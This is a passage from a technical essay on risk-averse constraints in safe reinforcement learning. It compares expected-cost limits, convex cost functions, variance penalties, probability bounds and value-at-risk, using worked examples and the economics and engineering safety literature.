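Samuelson also explained that safety in numbers comes from dividing a risk. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles its largest possible loss, but the risk per owner falls when more owners share the same ships. He therefore thought his colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2. Similarly, splitting one gambling run into 1,000 independent runs with a thousandth of the harm each would leave the average total at 9 but reduce its standard deviation from about 90 to 2.8. Expected cost is a sensible measure when every run's possible harm is small compared with the total the designer can tolerate.

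### Irreversible harm and shared failures

The repetition argument assumes that the runs continue after a disaster. The gambling policy has a 63% chance of at least one disaster in the first 100 runs and is almost certain to have one within 1,000. If the first disaster destroys the system or ends the project, the later runs that would have brought the average down never happen. Stopping early even makes the policy look better, because the total cost stays at 900 and C leaves out the value of everything the system would have done later.

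Wachi and colleagues note that conventional reinforcement learning algorithms make a related assumption, that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. This assumption fails when an agent cannot recover from a catastrophic action. They describe an algorithm by Moldovan and Abbeel that instead requires the agent to be able to return to its safe starting state. A defender of expected cost could assign irreversible harm a much higher cost, but the defence would then rest on a changed cost function rather than on averaging over many runs.

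Like Samuelson's theorem, the argument also assumes that runs fail independently. Copies of one trained system have the same policy, so an unusual situation that makes one fail may make them all fail. Suppose an operator has 1,000 copies, each doing one run a day, and on 1% of days some common cause makes every copy cost 900. Each copy still has a mean cost of 9, but the fleet's daily total is zero on 99% of days and 900,000 on the rest. Its standard deviation is about 89,500, instead of the 2,832 it would be if failures were independent. Adding copies doesn't smooth this out, because averaging works only across days, and 45,000 independent days would take 123 years.

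Even partial dependence between copies limits how much repetition can reduce risk. If the costs of any two copies have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the average cost per copy cannot fall below √0.1 × 89.5, or about 28, however large the fleet. That is much larger than the gambling policy's advantage in mean cost, which is only 1.

Limiting the CVaR of a single run would not solve this problem, because the distribution of C for one copy is the same whether the copies fail together or separately. The designer would have to treat a day's operation of the whole fleet as one run and limit the CVaR of its total cost.

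## Building risk aversion into the cost function

A designer who gives irreversible harm a much higher cost is still taking an average, but of different numbers. The same idea works for harm of every size. The designer picks an increasing function f, applies it to the total cost of each run, and limits the mean of the result:

E[f(C)] ≤ d

If f is convex, it gets steeper as C grows, so each additional unit of harm adds more to f(C) than the one before. A mean-preserving spread of C therefore never lowers E[f(C)], which makes a limit on E[f(C)] risk-averse in Rothschild and Stiglitz's sense. Smith and Chapman (2021), in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*, call C the objective cost and f(C) the subjective cost. They describe an exponential f as the standard approach to risk-averse control.

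On this view, taking a mean is fine, but the ordinary limit takes the mean of raw costs, which wrongly counts a run costing 900 as exactly 90 times as bad as a run costing 10.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known argument for averaging, which derives it from conditions on a person's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) states these conditions for lotteries, which assign a probability to each outcome. A policy is a lottery in this sense, with the cost of a run as the outcome.

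- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who likes K at least as much as L, and L at least as much as M, also likes K at least as much as M.
- Continuity: if L ranks between K and M, some mixture of K and M is exactly as good as L.
- Independence: a person who likes K at least as much as L also likes a mixture of K and M at least as much as the same mixture of L and M, and vice versa.

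Anyone who meets all four conditions ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function of the outcome, called the utility function. Preferences determine this function except for its zero point and unit, as with a temperature scale. When outcomes are costs, f is the utility function with its sign reversed.

The independence axiom makes the ranking linear in the probabilities. Suppose a designer prefers the steady policy to the gambling policy, and a coin toss will decide whether the agent follows the designer's choice or some third policy. The designer's choice matters only if the coin doesn't select the third policy, and in that case the comparison is the same as before. So the designer should still choose the steady policy.

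The theorem does not determine f, but continuity suggests a way to find it. Suppose each run of a policy costs either 900 or nothing. A designer can then be asked how likely a cost of 900 would have to be for the policy to be as bad as a guaranteed cost of 10. If f(0) = 0 and the answer is p, then f(10) = p × f(900). The ordinary cost implies p = 1/90, which is why it favors the gambling policy, whose bad runs are slightly rarer than that. A designer who answers 1 in 1,000 treats a cost of 900 as 1,000 times as bad as a cost of 10.

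A budget on an average violates the independence axiom of expected utility. With a budget of 10, a CMDP ranks the delivery robot's slow route above the shortcut, because the shortcut is over budget. But it ranks taking the shortcut in one run out of 90, and the slow route in the rest, above always taking the slow route. Under expected utility, a random choice between two policies is never better than the better of the two. A designer who strictly followed von Neumann and Morgenstern would therefore drop the budget and subtract a fixed multiple of f(C) from the reward. The designer would then again have to choose a penalty before training, so in practice they may prefer to apply f to the cost and keep the budget.

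### The Arrow–Pratt measure

The economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt gave their names to a measure of how risk-averse a utility function is. For costs it is

A(c) = f″(c) / f′(c),

the rate at which the slope of f increases, divided by the slope. The second derivative alone would not do, because multiplying f by 2 doubles it without changing any preference. For small risks, half of A times the variance is approximately the extra certain cost that someone would accept to avoid a gamble.

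If f(c) = c², then A(c) = 1/c, so the designer becomes less risk-averse as harm accumulates. This is why a designer who minimizes the expected square of total harm accepts a gambling run once the harm has passed 4,000. At that point A = 0.00025, and half of this times the gambling policy's variance of 8,019 is almost 1, the difference between the two policies' means. If f(c) = e^(βc), then A equals β at every level of harm, so past harm has no effect on the next choice.

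### Curved costs for the two policies

| Quantity averaged | Steady policy | Gambling policy | Chance of a 900 run that is as bad as a certain 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 9 | 1 in 90 |
| C² | 100 | 8,100 | 1 in 8,100 |
| e^(0.01C) | 1.11 | 82.0 | about 1 in 77,000 |
| 1 if C is above 100, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.01 | none |

Any budget of at least 100 but less than 8,100 on the expected squared cost allows the steady policy and excludes the gambling policy.

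Squared costs also change the delivery robot's behavior. With a budget of 100 on E[C²], the ordinary route is just within the limit and earns 101. The shortcut has a squared cost of 810,000, so the robot could take it in only one run out of 8,100, for a mean reward of 100.01. The ordinary route is now the best choice, and the robot gains nothing by randomizing.

A budget on a squared cost loses one of the advantages that Ramirez and colleagues see in constraints, since a limit of 100 squared units means little to most people. Reversing f after averaging restores the original units. The square root of the expected square is 10 for the steady policy and 90 for the gambling policy. For exponential costs, the corresponding measure is

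(1/β) ln E[e^(βC)].

At β = 0.01, the measure gives 10 for the steady policy and about 441 for the gambling policy. As β approaches zero, the measure approaches the mean, so the gambling policy ranks first again once β falls below about 0.00023.

The last row of the table uses an indicator, which is 1 when a condition holds and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability that the condition holds. A limit on the probability of a run costing more than 100 is therefore a limit on the expected value of a changed cost. But an indicator is not convex. It gives the same value to costs of 101 and 900, and it rates a coin toss between 0 and 202 as better than a guaranteed cost of 101, although the means are equal. A convex alternative is max{0, C − 100}, which counts only the excess over 100 and averages 0 for the steady policy and 8 for the gambling policy. Similar rectified costs appear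 in work on language models.

### Why a per-step cost cannot follow the curve

All these functions apply to the total cost of a run, but reinforcement learning algorithms receive costs one step at a time. In the speeding tasks, each step costs 0 or 1, and squaring changes neither value. Ten unsafe steps would therefore still cost 10 in total, whereas squaring the total gives 100. Choosing other values for the two costs doesn't help, because if each unsafe step costs u and each safe step costs v, a run of 1,000 steps with k unsafe ones costs ku + (1,000 − k)v, which is linear in k.

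Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version of this for discounted rewards, and it applies equally to costs. Take two reward functions that depend only on the current state and action. Let G₁ and G₂ be the discounted totals they give a run, and let the discount factor γ, by which each later step counts for less, be at least 0.5. If the two totals put all runs in the same order, then

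G₁ = bG₂ + a

for some a and some positive b. The only transformations a designer can write as another per-step reward are thus affine: multiplying the total by a constant and adding a constant. This rules out exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utilities, which include the standard ways of expressing risk aversion.

The proof uses runs made up of only two kinds of step, so both discounted totals depend linearly on the share of the discounted weight that falls on one kind. When γ is at least 0.5, choosing when each kind occurs can produce any share from 0 to 1, much as binary digits can produce any fraction. If the two kinds are the steps with the lowest and highest reward, these runs cover every discounted total reward that any run can have. Skalse and Abate do not know whether the condition on γ is necessary, but it excludes little, since designers typically set γ to 0.9 or more.

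The value of a gamble can depend on what has already happened. Suppose a robot must choose between a certain further cost of 10 and a 1% chance of a further 900, and its designer wants to minimize the probability of a total above 100. If the robot has already incurred a cost of 50, it should take the certain cost, which brings the total to 60. If it has already incurred 95, the certain cost would put it over the threshold, so it should take the gamble, which gives it a 99% chance of staying under. The robot's surroundings and options may be identical in both cases. But an ordinary per-step reward always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and such a policy cannot distinguish the two cases.

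Tree-shaped environments, in which each state can be reached by only one sequence of earlier steps, are an exception. Each state then determines the whole history, so a designer can attach any transformation of the total to the final states. Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the resulting reward would produce different behavior in other environments.

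If a policy takes one fixed action in each state, a designer can make it optimal with a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for every other. One could also object that this is enough, since the designer only needs the best policy to score highest. Skalse and Abate reply that training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. This method also requires the designer to know the right action in advance.

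### Adding the running total to the state

The theorem holds the states fixed, and adding the cost so far to the state removes the obstacle. Without discounting, the designer can then charge each step

f(total after the step) − f(total before the step).

Over a run, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving f(C) − f(0). With squared costs, the first unsafe step costs 1, the tenth costs 19 and the 900th costs 1,799. With the indicator, only the step that takes the total above 100 has a nonzero cost. These are ordinary per-step costs, so an algorithm for expected-cost limits can use them unchanged.

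*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this result that includes discounting. The running total, which the paper calls stock, also addresses Skalse and Abate's objection about tree-shaped environments, because the agent can compute it from the costs it observes without knowing how the environment works. The reduction works only for expected utilities, but the running total also helps to optimize CVaR if it starts at a suitable value.

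Discounting restricts the choice of f. There must be some number α for which

f(γc) = αf(c) + (1 − α)f(0)

at every c. Squares satisfy this with α = γ², but exponentials do not. If a discounted task also has no fixed end, the slope of f must stay bounded, which excludes squares and indicators as well.

Ávila Pires and colleagues show how an indicator can fail in such a task. An agent can collect a reward of 1 and stop, or it can wait, and it tries to maximize the probability that its discounted total is above zero. Waiting one more step does no harm as long as the agent collects the reward eventually, so an algorithm that improves one decision at a time may settle on waiting at every step and never collect the reward. These restrictions do not apply to undiscounted runs of limited length, such as those in the speeding tasks.

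The running total makes the learning problem larger. In a speeding task, the total can take 1,001 values, so an algorithm that keeps a table with one entry per state would need up to 1,001 times as many entries. A neural network can take the total as one more input and generalize between similar totals. Ávila Pires and colleagues did this with a modified DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning agent, and tested it on small grid worlds and the video game Pong. They expect that larger problems may need a better way of feeding the total into the network.

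High totals may also be rare in training, which leaves the agent little practice where f is steepest. And the agent has to keep measuring its costs after training, because its policy depends on the running total. A policy that depends only on the agent's surroundings would not need a cost sensor once it is in use.

With an exponential cost, past harm h multiplies the cost of every option by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged, because e^(β(h + c)) = e^(βh) × e^(βc), where c is the harm still to come. Without discounting, an algorithm can therefore optimize an exponential cost by multiplying the contributions of successive steps, without tracking the total harm so far.

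Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* that discounting shrinks the effective risk aversion by a factor of γ at each step. With γ = 0.99, it falls to about 37% of its original value after 100 steps, so the best action in the same state can change over time. They study an older formulation that holds risk aversion constant. It yields a policy that depends only on the state, but this policy minimizes an upper bound on the expected exponential cost and may not minimize the cost itself.

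Their example resembles the choice between the steady and gambling policies. A safe action earns nothing. A risky action earns 1 but has a 1% chance of trapping the agent in a state worth −100. Under risk-neutral learning with γ = 0.9, the risky action is worth 0.917 and the safe one 0.826, so the agent takes the risk. With a risk parameter of 0.1, the risky action is worth −47.59 and the safe one 0, so the agent stays safe. With a parameter below about 0.002, the agent would still take the risk.

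### Choosing the curve

A function that looks reasonable for small harms can imply extreme caution about large ones. With exponential costs and β = 0.01, a coin toss between costs of 0 and 20 is as bad as a certain cost of 10.5, which seems only slightly cautious. But a designer using this function would rather have every run cost 440 than accept the gambling policy, which costs nothing in 99% of runs. A 1% chance of a cost of 10,000 would be about as bad as a certain cost of 9,540.

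Matthew Rabin proved a general result of this kind in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000). Suppose a person maximizes expected utility and, at every level of wealth, would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. That person must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large. Rabin concluded that curvature is an implausible explanation for caution over modest stakes. A designer can avoid the problem by keeping f nearly straight for small costs and bending it only where harm becomes serious, but must then decide where that is. Abandoning expected utility does not automatically avoid the problem either, since Safra and Segal found in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (2008) that similar arguments apply to more general theories.

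Adding a curve means the designer has to choose more numbers, and it isn't clear that designers choose such numbers well. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a review by Knox and colleagues of published reward functions for self-driving cars. Even under the most risk-averse of these functions, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the reviewers estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers do in the United States.

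A convex f can also misdescribe the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two people who both prefer one cup of coffee to a coin toss between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but dislikes taking the risk. Expected utility has to represent both with the same kind of curve. Similarly, if every speeding step puts a bystander in the same danger, the 900th is no worse than the first, yet a designer may still want to avoid runs with 900 of them. A convex f would represent that preference by counting later steps as more harmful than earlier ones.

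Defenders can answer that f represents only the designer's preferences and makes no claim about the harm itself. That is a consistent position, but it means that no fact about the harm can show which f is right. The designer's own judgements about gambles have to settle it, and those judgements may not fit any curve. The economist Maurice Allais gave the classic example in 1953, with two separate choices:

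| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 10% chance of $5 million | 11% chance of $1 million |
| Second choice | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing | $1 million for certain |

Most people choose A in the first case and B in the second. The second pair is the same as the first, except that an 89% chance of nothing becomes an 89% chance of $1 million in both options. Independence requires the same choice in both cases, so no utility function can produce this pattern.

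Some defenders of expected utility redescribe the outcomes to include regret, so that getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed million is worse than simply getting nothing. But with enough redescription, any choices become consistent with the theory. Other theorists conclude that it can be rational to violate independence. The philosopher Lara Buchak, for example, allows a person to give extra weight to the worst outcomes because they are the worst, even if every unit of harm is equally bad.

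CVaR also violates independence, so the standard objections apply. A person who violates independence may make a plan and then want to abandon it halfway through, although nothing unexpected has happened, and may even turn down free information.

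## Penalising variance

A convex cost function needs a value for every possible level of harm. A designer who wants fewer choices can keep the raw cost and add a penalty for its spread. The constraint is then

E[C] + kσ(C) ≤ d

where σ(C) is the standard deviation of a run's cost and k sets how heavily spread counts. With k = 0 this is the ordinary expected-cost limit. Some methods use the variance σ² in place of σ, but the right value of k then depends on the units of cost.

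The steady policy scores 10 at every k because its cost never varies. The gambling policy scores 9 + 89.5k, which is worse than 10 once k exceeds about 0.011. At k = 1 it scores 98.5, so any budget of at least 10 but below 98.5 allows the steady policy and excludes the gambling one.

The penalty also stops the delivery robot from tossing a coin to choose between the shortcut and the slow route. With k = 3 and a budget of 10, it could take the shortcut in only about one run in 73,000, and would gain almost nothing over always taking the slow route. The ordinary route costs 10 every time, so it is just within the limit, and its reward of 101 is the best available.

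### Portfolios and public safety

The idea comes from finance. In *Portfolio Selection* (1952), the economist Harry Markowitz rejected the view that investors do or should maximize expected return alone. An investor who did this would put all their money into the asset with the highest expected return, however risky. He proposed treating expected return as desirable and variance as undesirable.

The variance of a portfolio depends on how its holdings move together. If they tend strongly to rise and fall together, the portfolio's returns vary widely however many holdings it has. *Markowitz Revisited* (1976) calls this the "law of the average covariance". For the same reason, an operator can reduce risk only so much by adding copies of an agent to a fleet if the copies tend to fail together. A limit on the variance of the fleet's total cost would account for these shared failures, but a limit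 on its expected total cost would not.

Engineers in the Netherlands proposed a similar rule for deaths. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, gives the criterion of the Dutch advisory committee on flood defences as

E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ 100β

where N is the number of people an activity kills in a year across the whole country, and the proposed value of k is 3. The factor β is larger for risks that people choose: 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving a car, 0.1 for flooding and 0.01 for living near a factory. The committee based its approach on accident statistics, assuming that they reveal which risks society accepts. Vrijling, van Hengel and Houben (1998), in *Acceptable risk as a basis for design*, describe the degree of protection as a political choice, and both β and k leave room for one.

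The purpose of k is to give more weight to rare accidents that kill many people. TU Delft's example compares a system with a 1% chance per year of killing one person to one with a 0.01% chance per year of killing 100. Both kill 0.01 people per year on average. But the standard deviation is about 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second, so with k = 3 they score 0.31 and 3.01.

This criterion leads to a simple rule for individual sites. If an accident kills n people and has a small annual probability P, its standard deviation is about n√P. For M independent sites, the total has a standard deviation of about n√(MP), and the mean is small enough to ignore. The criterion then becomes

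P ≤ (100β / k√M)² / n².

With β = 0.03, k = 3 and 1,000 sites, the right-hand side is 0.001/n², the reference level that Dutch policy uses for industrial installations. An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be 100 times rarer, rather than ten times rarer as under an expected-value limit.

Dutch flood policy relied on expected values for much longer. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, written before the country revised its flood standards, reports that the existing standards came largely from cost-benefit analyses that minimised the sum of spending on defences and expected losses. *How safe is safe enough?* notes that the industrial criteria are averse to large accidents, while the flood analyses count every death equally.

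### Bounds on the tail

If costs are normally distributed, the mean μ and standard deviation σ determine every tail measure. For example, the average of the worst 10% of runs is μ + 1.75σ, so limiting μ + 1.75σ is the same as limiting that average. The same holds, with other multipliers, for any family of distributions that differ only in their centre and scale. Zhang and Sjölund equate higher variance with higher risk. They model cost as normal, and under that assumption they are right whenever the means are equal.

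A normal distribution is a reasonable model when a run's cost is the sum of many small, largely independent contributions, but it is a bad model of the gambling policy. With that policy's mean and standard deviation, it would give 46% of runs a negative cost. It would also put the average cost of the worst 1% of runs at 248 instead of 900, and of the worst 10% at 166 instead of 90.

Cantelli's inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For any t > 0,

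P(C ≥ μ + t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²).

For the gambling policy, a cost of 900 is 891 above the mean, so the bound is 8,019 / (8,019 + 891²) = 0.01, which is exactly the probability of a disaster. The inequality implies that if μ + 3σ is within budget, at most 10% of runs can exceed the budget. If costs were normally distributed, that limit would be about 0.1%.

*Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) uses Cantelli's inequality to find the highest value a quantile can have for a given mean and variance, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) bases a training method on it. For any cost distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, at most 5% of runs can cost more than μ + 4.36σ. Knowing more about the distribution's shape gives a tighter bound. If it has a single peak, for example, a formula in *Peak Value-at-Risk Estimation of Stochastic Processes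 using Occupation Measures* (2023) lowers this level to μ + 2.81σ.

There is a similar bound on the average of the worst runs. Suppose the worst share α of runs averages a more than the mean. The other runs must then average αa/(1 − α) less than the mean. Even if costs do not vary within either group, the variance is

αa² + (1 − α) × (αa/(1 − α))² = a²α/(1 − α).

Any variation within the groups adds to this, so σ² is at least that large. Solving for a gives

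average of the worst share ≤ μ + σ√((1 − α)/α).

*Distributions or Quantiles?* (2026) generalises this to measures that weight parts of the distribution differently. For each measure, the worst possible value is μ plus σ times the standard deviation of the weights.

| Worst share α | Average if costs are normal | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | μ + 1.75σ | μ + 3σ |
| 5% | μ + 2.06σ | μ + 4.36σ |
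| 1% | μ + 2.67σ | μ + 9.95σ |

At α = 0.1 the multiplier is 3, the value in the Dutch proposal. Limiting μ + 3σ to 10 thus guarantees that the worst 10% of runs average at most 10, and the steady policy meets this limit. The designer had to limit μ to 1 to get the same guarantee from the mean alone, which excluded the steady policy.

The bound can be far too cautious. For the gambling policy, it limits the average cost of the worst 10% of runs to 278, but the actual average is 90. If costs cannot be negative, the simpler bound E[C]/α also applies, and here it gives exactly 90. *Assessing Financial Model Risk* (2013) found that Cantelli bounds on quantiles are broadly three to four times as large as the values for a normal distribution.

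### Unusually good runs

Variance treats a run that costs much less than the mean in the same way as one that costs much more. Consider a policy that costs 10 in 90% of runs and nothing in the other 10%. It is never worse than the steady policy and sometimes better. Its mean is 9, and its variance is

0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 9² = 9.

The variable policy's mean cost plus k times its variance is 9 + 9k, which exceeds the steady policy's 10 when k is above 1/9. If the penalty uses the standard deviation, which is 3, the total exceeds 10 when k is above 1/3. With the standard deviation and k = 3, the variable policy's total is 18, so a limit of 15 would exclude it and admit the steady policy. The agent could then meet the limit by causing a cost of 10 in the runs that would otherwise have been free.

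Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, warn that partway through a run, after unexpectedly large rewards, an agent may deliberately seek losses to keep the variance small. In one of their examples, the agent can take a first step that gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and then choose whether to collect a further 1. If the variance must be zero, the best policy collects the second reward only when the first was 0. The total is then always 1, but the agent turns down a guaranteed reward whenever the first was 1.

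Penalising variability in cost can favour a policy that causes needless harm. Suppose the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses whether to cause a further cost of 1 that benefits no one. If it never does, the total cost has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. If it does so only when the first step costs 0, the total is always 1. A designer who minimises the mean plus k standard deviations prefers the second policy whenever k is above 1.

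### Equal variance, different tails

Two policies can have the same mean and variance but very different worst runs. For example, one might cost 0 or 20 with equal probability, while the other costs 9.0 in 99% of runs and 109.5 in the remaining 1%.

| | 0 or 20 | 9.0 or 109.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 10 |
| Average of worst 10% | 20 | 19.0 |
| Average of worst 5% | 20 | 29.1 |
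| Average of worst 1% | 20 | 109.5 |

These policies have the same mean and variance, so no limit on any combination of the two can separate them. A limit on the expected squared cost can't either, because it is 200 for both. But the first policy has the higher average cost over the worst 10% of runs, and the second has the higher average over the worst 5%. The order changes at about α = 0.09, so even a designer who cares only about the tail must decide how much of it to consider.

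Rothschild and Stiglitz explained why variance is a poor definition of risk. Variance ranks any two distributions with the same mean, even though risk-averse people can reasonably disagree about many such pairs. Rothschild and Stiglitz's definition leaves those pairs unranked.

In one such pair, the first policy costs 108 in 1% of runs and 8 in the rest, while the second costs 30 in 30% of runs and 0 in the rest. A designer who minimizes expected squared cost prefers the first policy (180 against 270). A designer who minimizes the expected excess over 50 prefers the second (0 against 0.58). Both designers are risk-averse, but ranking the policies by variance matches only the first designer's preference.

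Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that variance always ranks distributions with equal means in the order a person prefers only if that person's utility function is quadratic. For any other risk-averse utility function, variance ranks some of these distributions differently. Higher variance therefore means higher risk when costs are normal with equal means or when the designer minimizes squared cost, but not in general.

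### The difficulty of planning

Variance is also hard to optimize over many steps. The variance of the total cost C is E[C²] − (E[C])², and because of the squared mean, an algorithm cannot split the calculation into separate steps the way the Bellman equation does for expected costs. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy achieves a given mean reward with a variance below a given limit.

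Their proof turns an old puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For example, 3, 5, 6 and 8 can be split this way because 3 + 8 = 5 + 6. In the planning problem, half of all runs end at once with a total of zero. In the other half, the agent chooses whether to add or subtract each number in the list. The variance is zero only if the agent's total is also zero, which requires an equal split. An efficient algorithm for limiting variance would therefore solve the puzzle efficiently, and nobody knows how to do that for every list.

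This problem becomes manageable if the numbers are small. For whole-number rewards, Mannor and Tsitsiklis add the running total to the state, as a designer would for a curved cost. They then divide the possible means into narrow bands, use a linear program to find the smallest expected square in each band, and subtract the squared mean to get the variance. The result is approximate, but the computing time is moderate if the rewards and the number of steps are moderate. If the policy must ignore the running total, the problem remains NP-hard even with small numbers.

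The theorem is a weaker argument against variance than it appears. The proof also applies to the expected square of the total, which is zero in the same cases, so penalising that instead does not avoid the difficulty. In the speeding tasks, the running total takes only 1,001 values, and the robot's many possible positions and movements are a greater obstacle.

Variance has the extra disadvantage that a limit on it does not fit a linear program exactly, even with the running total in the state, because the achievable pairs of mean and variance need not form a convex set. A limit on expected squared cost does fit once the state includes the running total. Mannor and Tsitsiklis could not find an efficient exact algorithm for a general variance limit, even when the rewards are small whole numbers. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still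 described the mean-variance problem for total reward over a fixed number of steps as lacking an efficient solution, and proposed its own algorithm.

### Semivariance and other replies

One way to avoid penalising unusually good runs is to count only deviations on the harmful side. For a cost C with mean μ, the semivariance is the expected value of max{0, C − μ}², and its square root is the standard semideviation. Markowitz suggested semivariance in 1959.

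Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999) showed in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models* that this removes the problem if k is at most 1. If every risk-averse person who prefers less harm likes policy A at least as much as policy B, then A's mean cost plus k semideviations is never higher than B's. The policy that costs nothing in 10% of runs has a semideviation of 0.95. At k = 1 it scores 9.95 and correctly ranks ahead of the steady policy. At k = 3 it scores 11.85 and wrongly ranks behind it.

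Semivariance also distinguishes the two policies with equal variance. At k = 1, the policy that costs 0 or 20 scores 17.1, and the one that sometimes costs 109.5 scores 19.9. But keeping k at or below 1 limits how much risk aversion a designer can express. A policy that costs 900 in one run out of 10,000 scores 9.1, so it ranks ahead of a certain cost of 10 even if the designer would prefer the certain cost.

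Ogryczak and Ruszczyński also found conditions under which the ordinary standard deviation is safe. If every run's cost is at most h standard deviations below the mean, k can be as large as 1/h. In the policy with free runs, those runs are three standard deviations below the mean, which gives the limit of 1/3 found above. The condition is much easier to meet for rare accidents, because a year with no deaths is only slightly better than average. In TU Delft's example of a 0.01% chance of 100 deaths, such a year is 0.01 standard deviations below the mean, so k could be as large as 100. The Dutch value of 3 is therefore reasonable for the accidents it was meant for, but it would be a poor choice for an agent that causes some harm in most runs.

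Another reply is that variance often gives nearly the right answer. Rothschild and Stiglitz quote the economist James Tobin, who said that critics of the variance method "owe us more than demonstrations that it rests on restrictive assumptions." Ogryczak and Ruszczyński describe comparisons using real investment data, one of which covered over 900 portfolios. These gave some support to the idea that the variance method leads to choices similar to those implied by the shared preferences of risk-averse investors. The main difference was that the variance method kept some portfolios with low returns and low variance that every risk-averse investor would reject. A CFA Institute review of Markowitz's later book, *Risk–Return Analysis*, reports his conclusion that the method is the best available for a wide range of portfolio problems.

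In *Markowitz Revisited*, he made the defence depend on how closely a function of mean and variance approximates expected utility. If the method is inadequate, he wrote, it merely gives "the wrong answer at low cost." The exponential cost measure with risk parameter β shows when the approximation works, since for small risks it is close to

E[C] + (β/2) × variance.

For the gambling policy with β = 0.0001, the approximation gives 9.40 and the exact measure 9.41. With β = 0.01, the approximation gives 49 and the exact measure 441. A slightly risk-averse designer can safely use the approximation, but a designer strongly averse to the disaster who used it would badly underestimate how much the disaster matters.

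A better reason to use variance is scarce data. If costs are roughly normal, 100 runs are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 7%, and the designer can then calculate the average of the worst 1%. Measuring that average directly would use only one of the 100 runs. But this advantage depends on ordinary runs being informative about extreme ones. The gambling policy has a 37% chance of producing no disaster in 100 runs, and the estimated mean and variance would then both be zero.

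## Limiting the probability of a bad run

Mean and variance describe extreme costs only indirectly. A designer can instead choose a cost that runs should not exceed and limit how often they exceed it:

P(C > t) ≤ p

where t is the threshold and p is the highest acceptable probability. This is a chance constraint. Wachi and colleagues describe a version for unsafe states, in which p limits the probability that the agent enters one at any point in the run. The limit has to cover the whole run because small risks add up. If each of 1,000 steps has an independent 0.1% chance of an accident, 63% of runs include at least one.

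A chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on value at risk (VaR), the smallest number v that the cost C exceeds with probability at most α. For example, at most 5% of runs cost more than 100 exactly when VaR at α = 0.05 is at most 100.

| | Steady policy | Gambling policy |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.5% of runs above 100 | allowed | excluded |
| At most 5% of runs above 100 | allowed | allowed |
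| VaR at α = 0.005 | 10 | 900 |
| VaR at α = 0.05 | 10 | 0 |

The gambling policy ends in disaster in exactly 1% of runs, so a cap of p on the probability of disaster excludes it only if p is below 1%. A cap of 0.5% allows only the steady policy, while a cap of 5% allows both. At α = 0.05, the gambling policy even has a better VaR than the steady one.

### The case for a probability limit

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many safety requirements in robotics are "naturally expressed as probabilistic constraints". Their example is a cap on the probability that a robot hits an obstacle during a run. Such a limit is also easy to audit, because an inspector only has to count the runs that break the rule, not measure how badly they break it.

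Some failures do not vary in severity, such as a robot's battery going flat. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization*, consider VaR more intuitive than CVaR for such failures.

An expected-cost limit can guarantee a low probability of failure, but it may be much stricter than necessary. A limit of 0.01 on the mean number of unsafe steps per run keeps bad runs to at most 1%, but if a bad run typically has 50 unsafe steps, the same limit allows only one bad run in 5,000. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses proven bounds to argue that limiting the probability directly gives a better trade-off between reward and safety.

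Engineers already state many safety standards as probabilities. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, gives its criteria for individuals as a risk of death per year in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, its guidance for sites with major accident hazards. Risktec describes the usual framework, which has two levels. A risk above the upper level is unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances, and a risk below the lower level needs no further reduction. Operators must reduce a risk between the two unless this is impracticable or the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

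To compare an agent with such a standard, the designer has to convert between runs and years. If a robot has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone in each run and does 1,000 runs a year, its chance of killing someone in a year is about one in 1,000.

### Harm beyond the threshold

A chance constraint does not limit how far a run's cost can exceed the threshold. Suppose the gambling policy's disaster costs 900,000 instead of 900. The policy still satisfies the 5% cap and violates the 0.5% cap, and its VaR at α = 0.05 is still 0. But its mean cost rises from 9 to 9,000, so it would now violate an expected-cost limit of 25. The 5% cap therefore gives less protection here than the expected-cost limit it was meant to improve on.

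An agent that maximizes reward can gain by using this freedom. Suppose the delivery robot may exceed a cost of 10 in at most 1% of runs. Its best policy is to take the shortcut in 1% of runs and the ordinary route in the rest, which raises its mean reward from 101 to 101.99. The same policy is best whether the shortcut's cost is 900 or 900,000.

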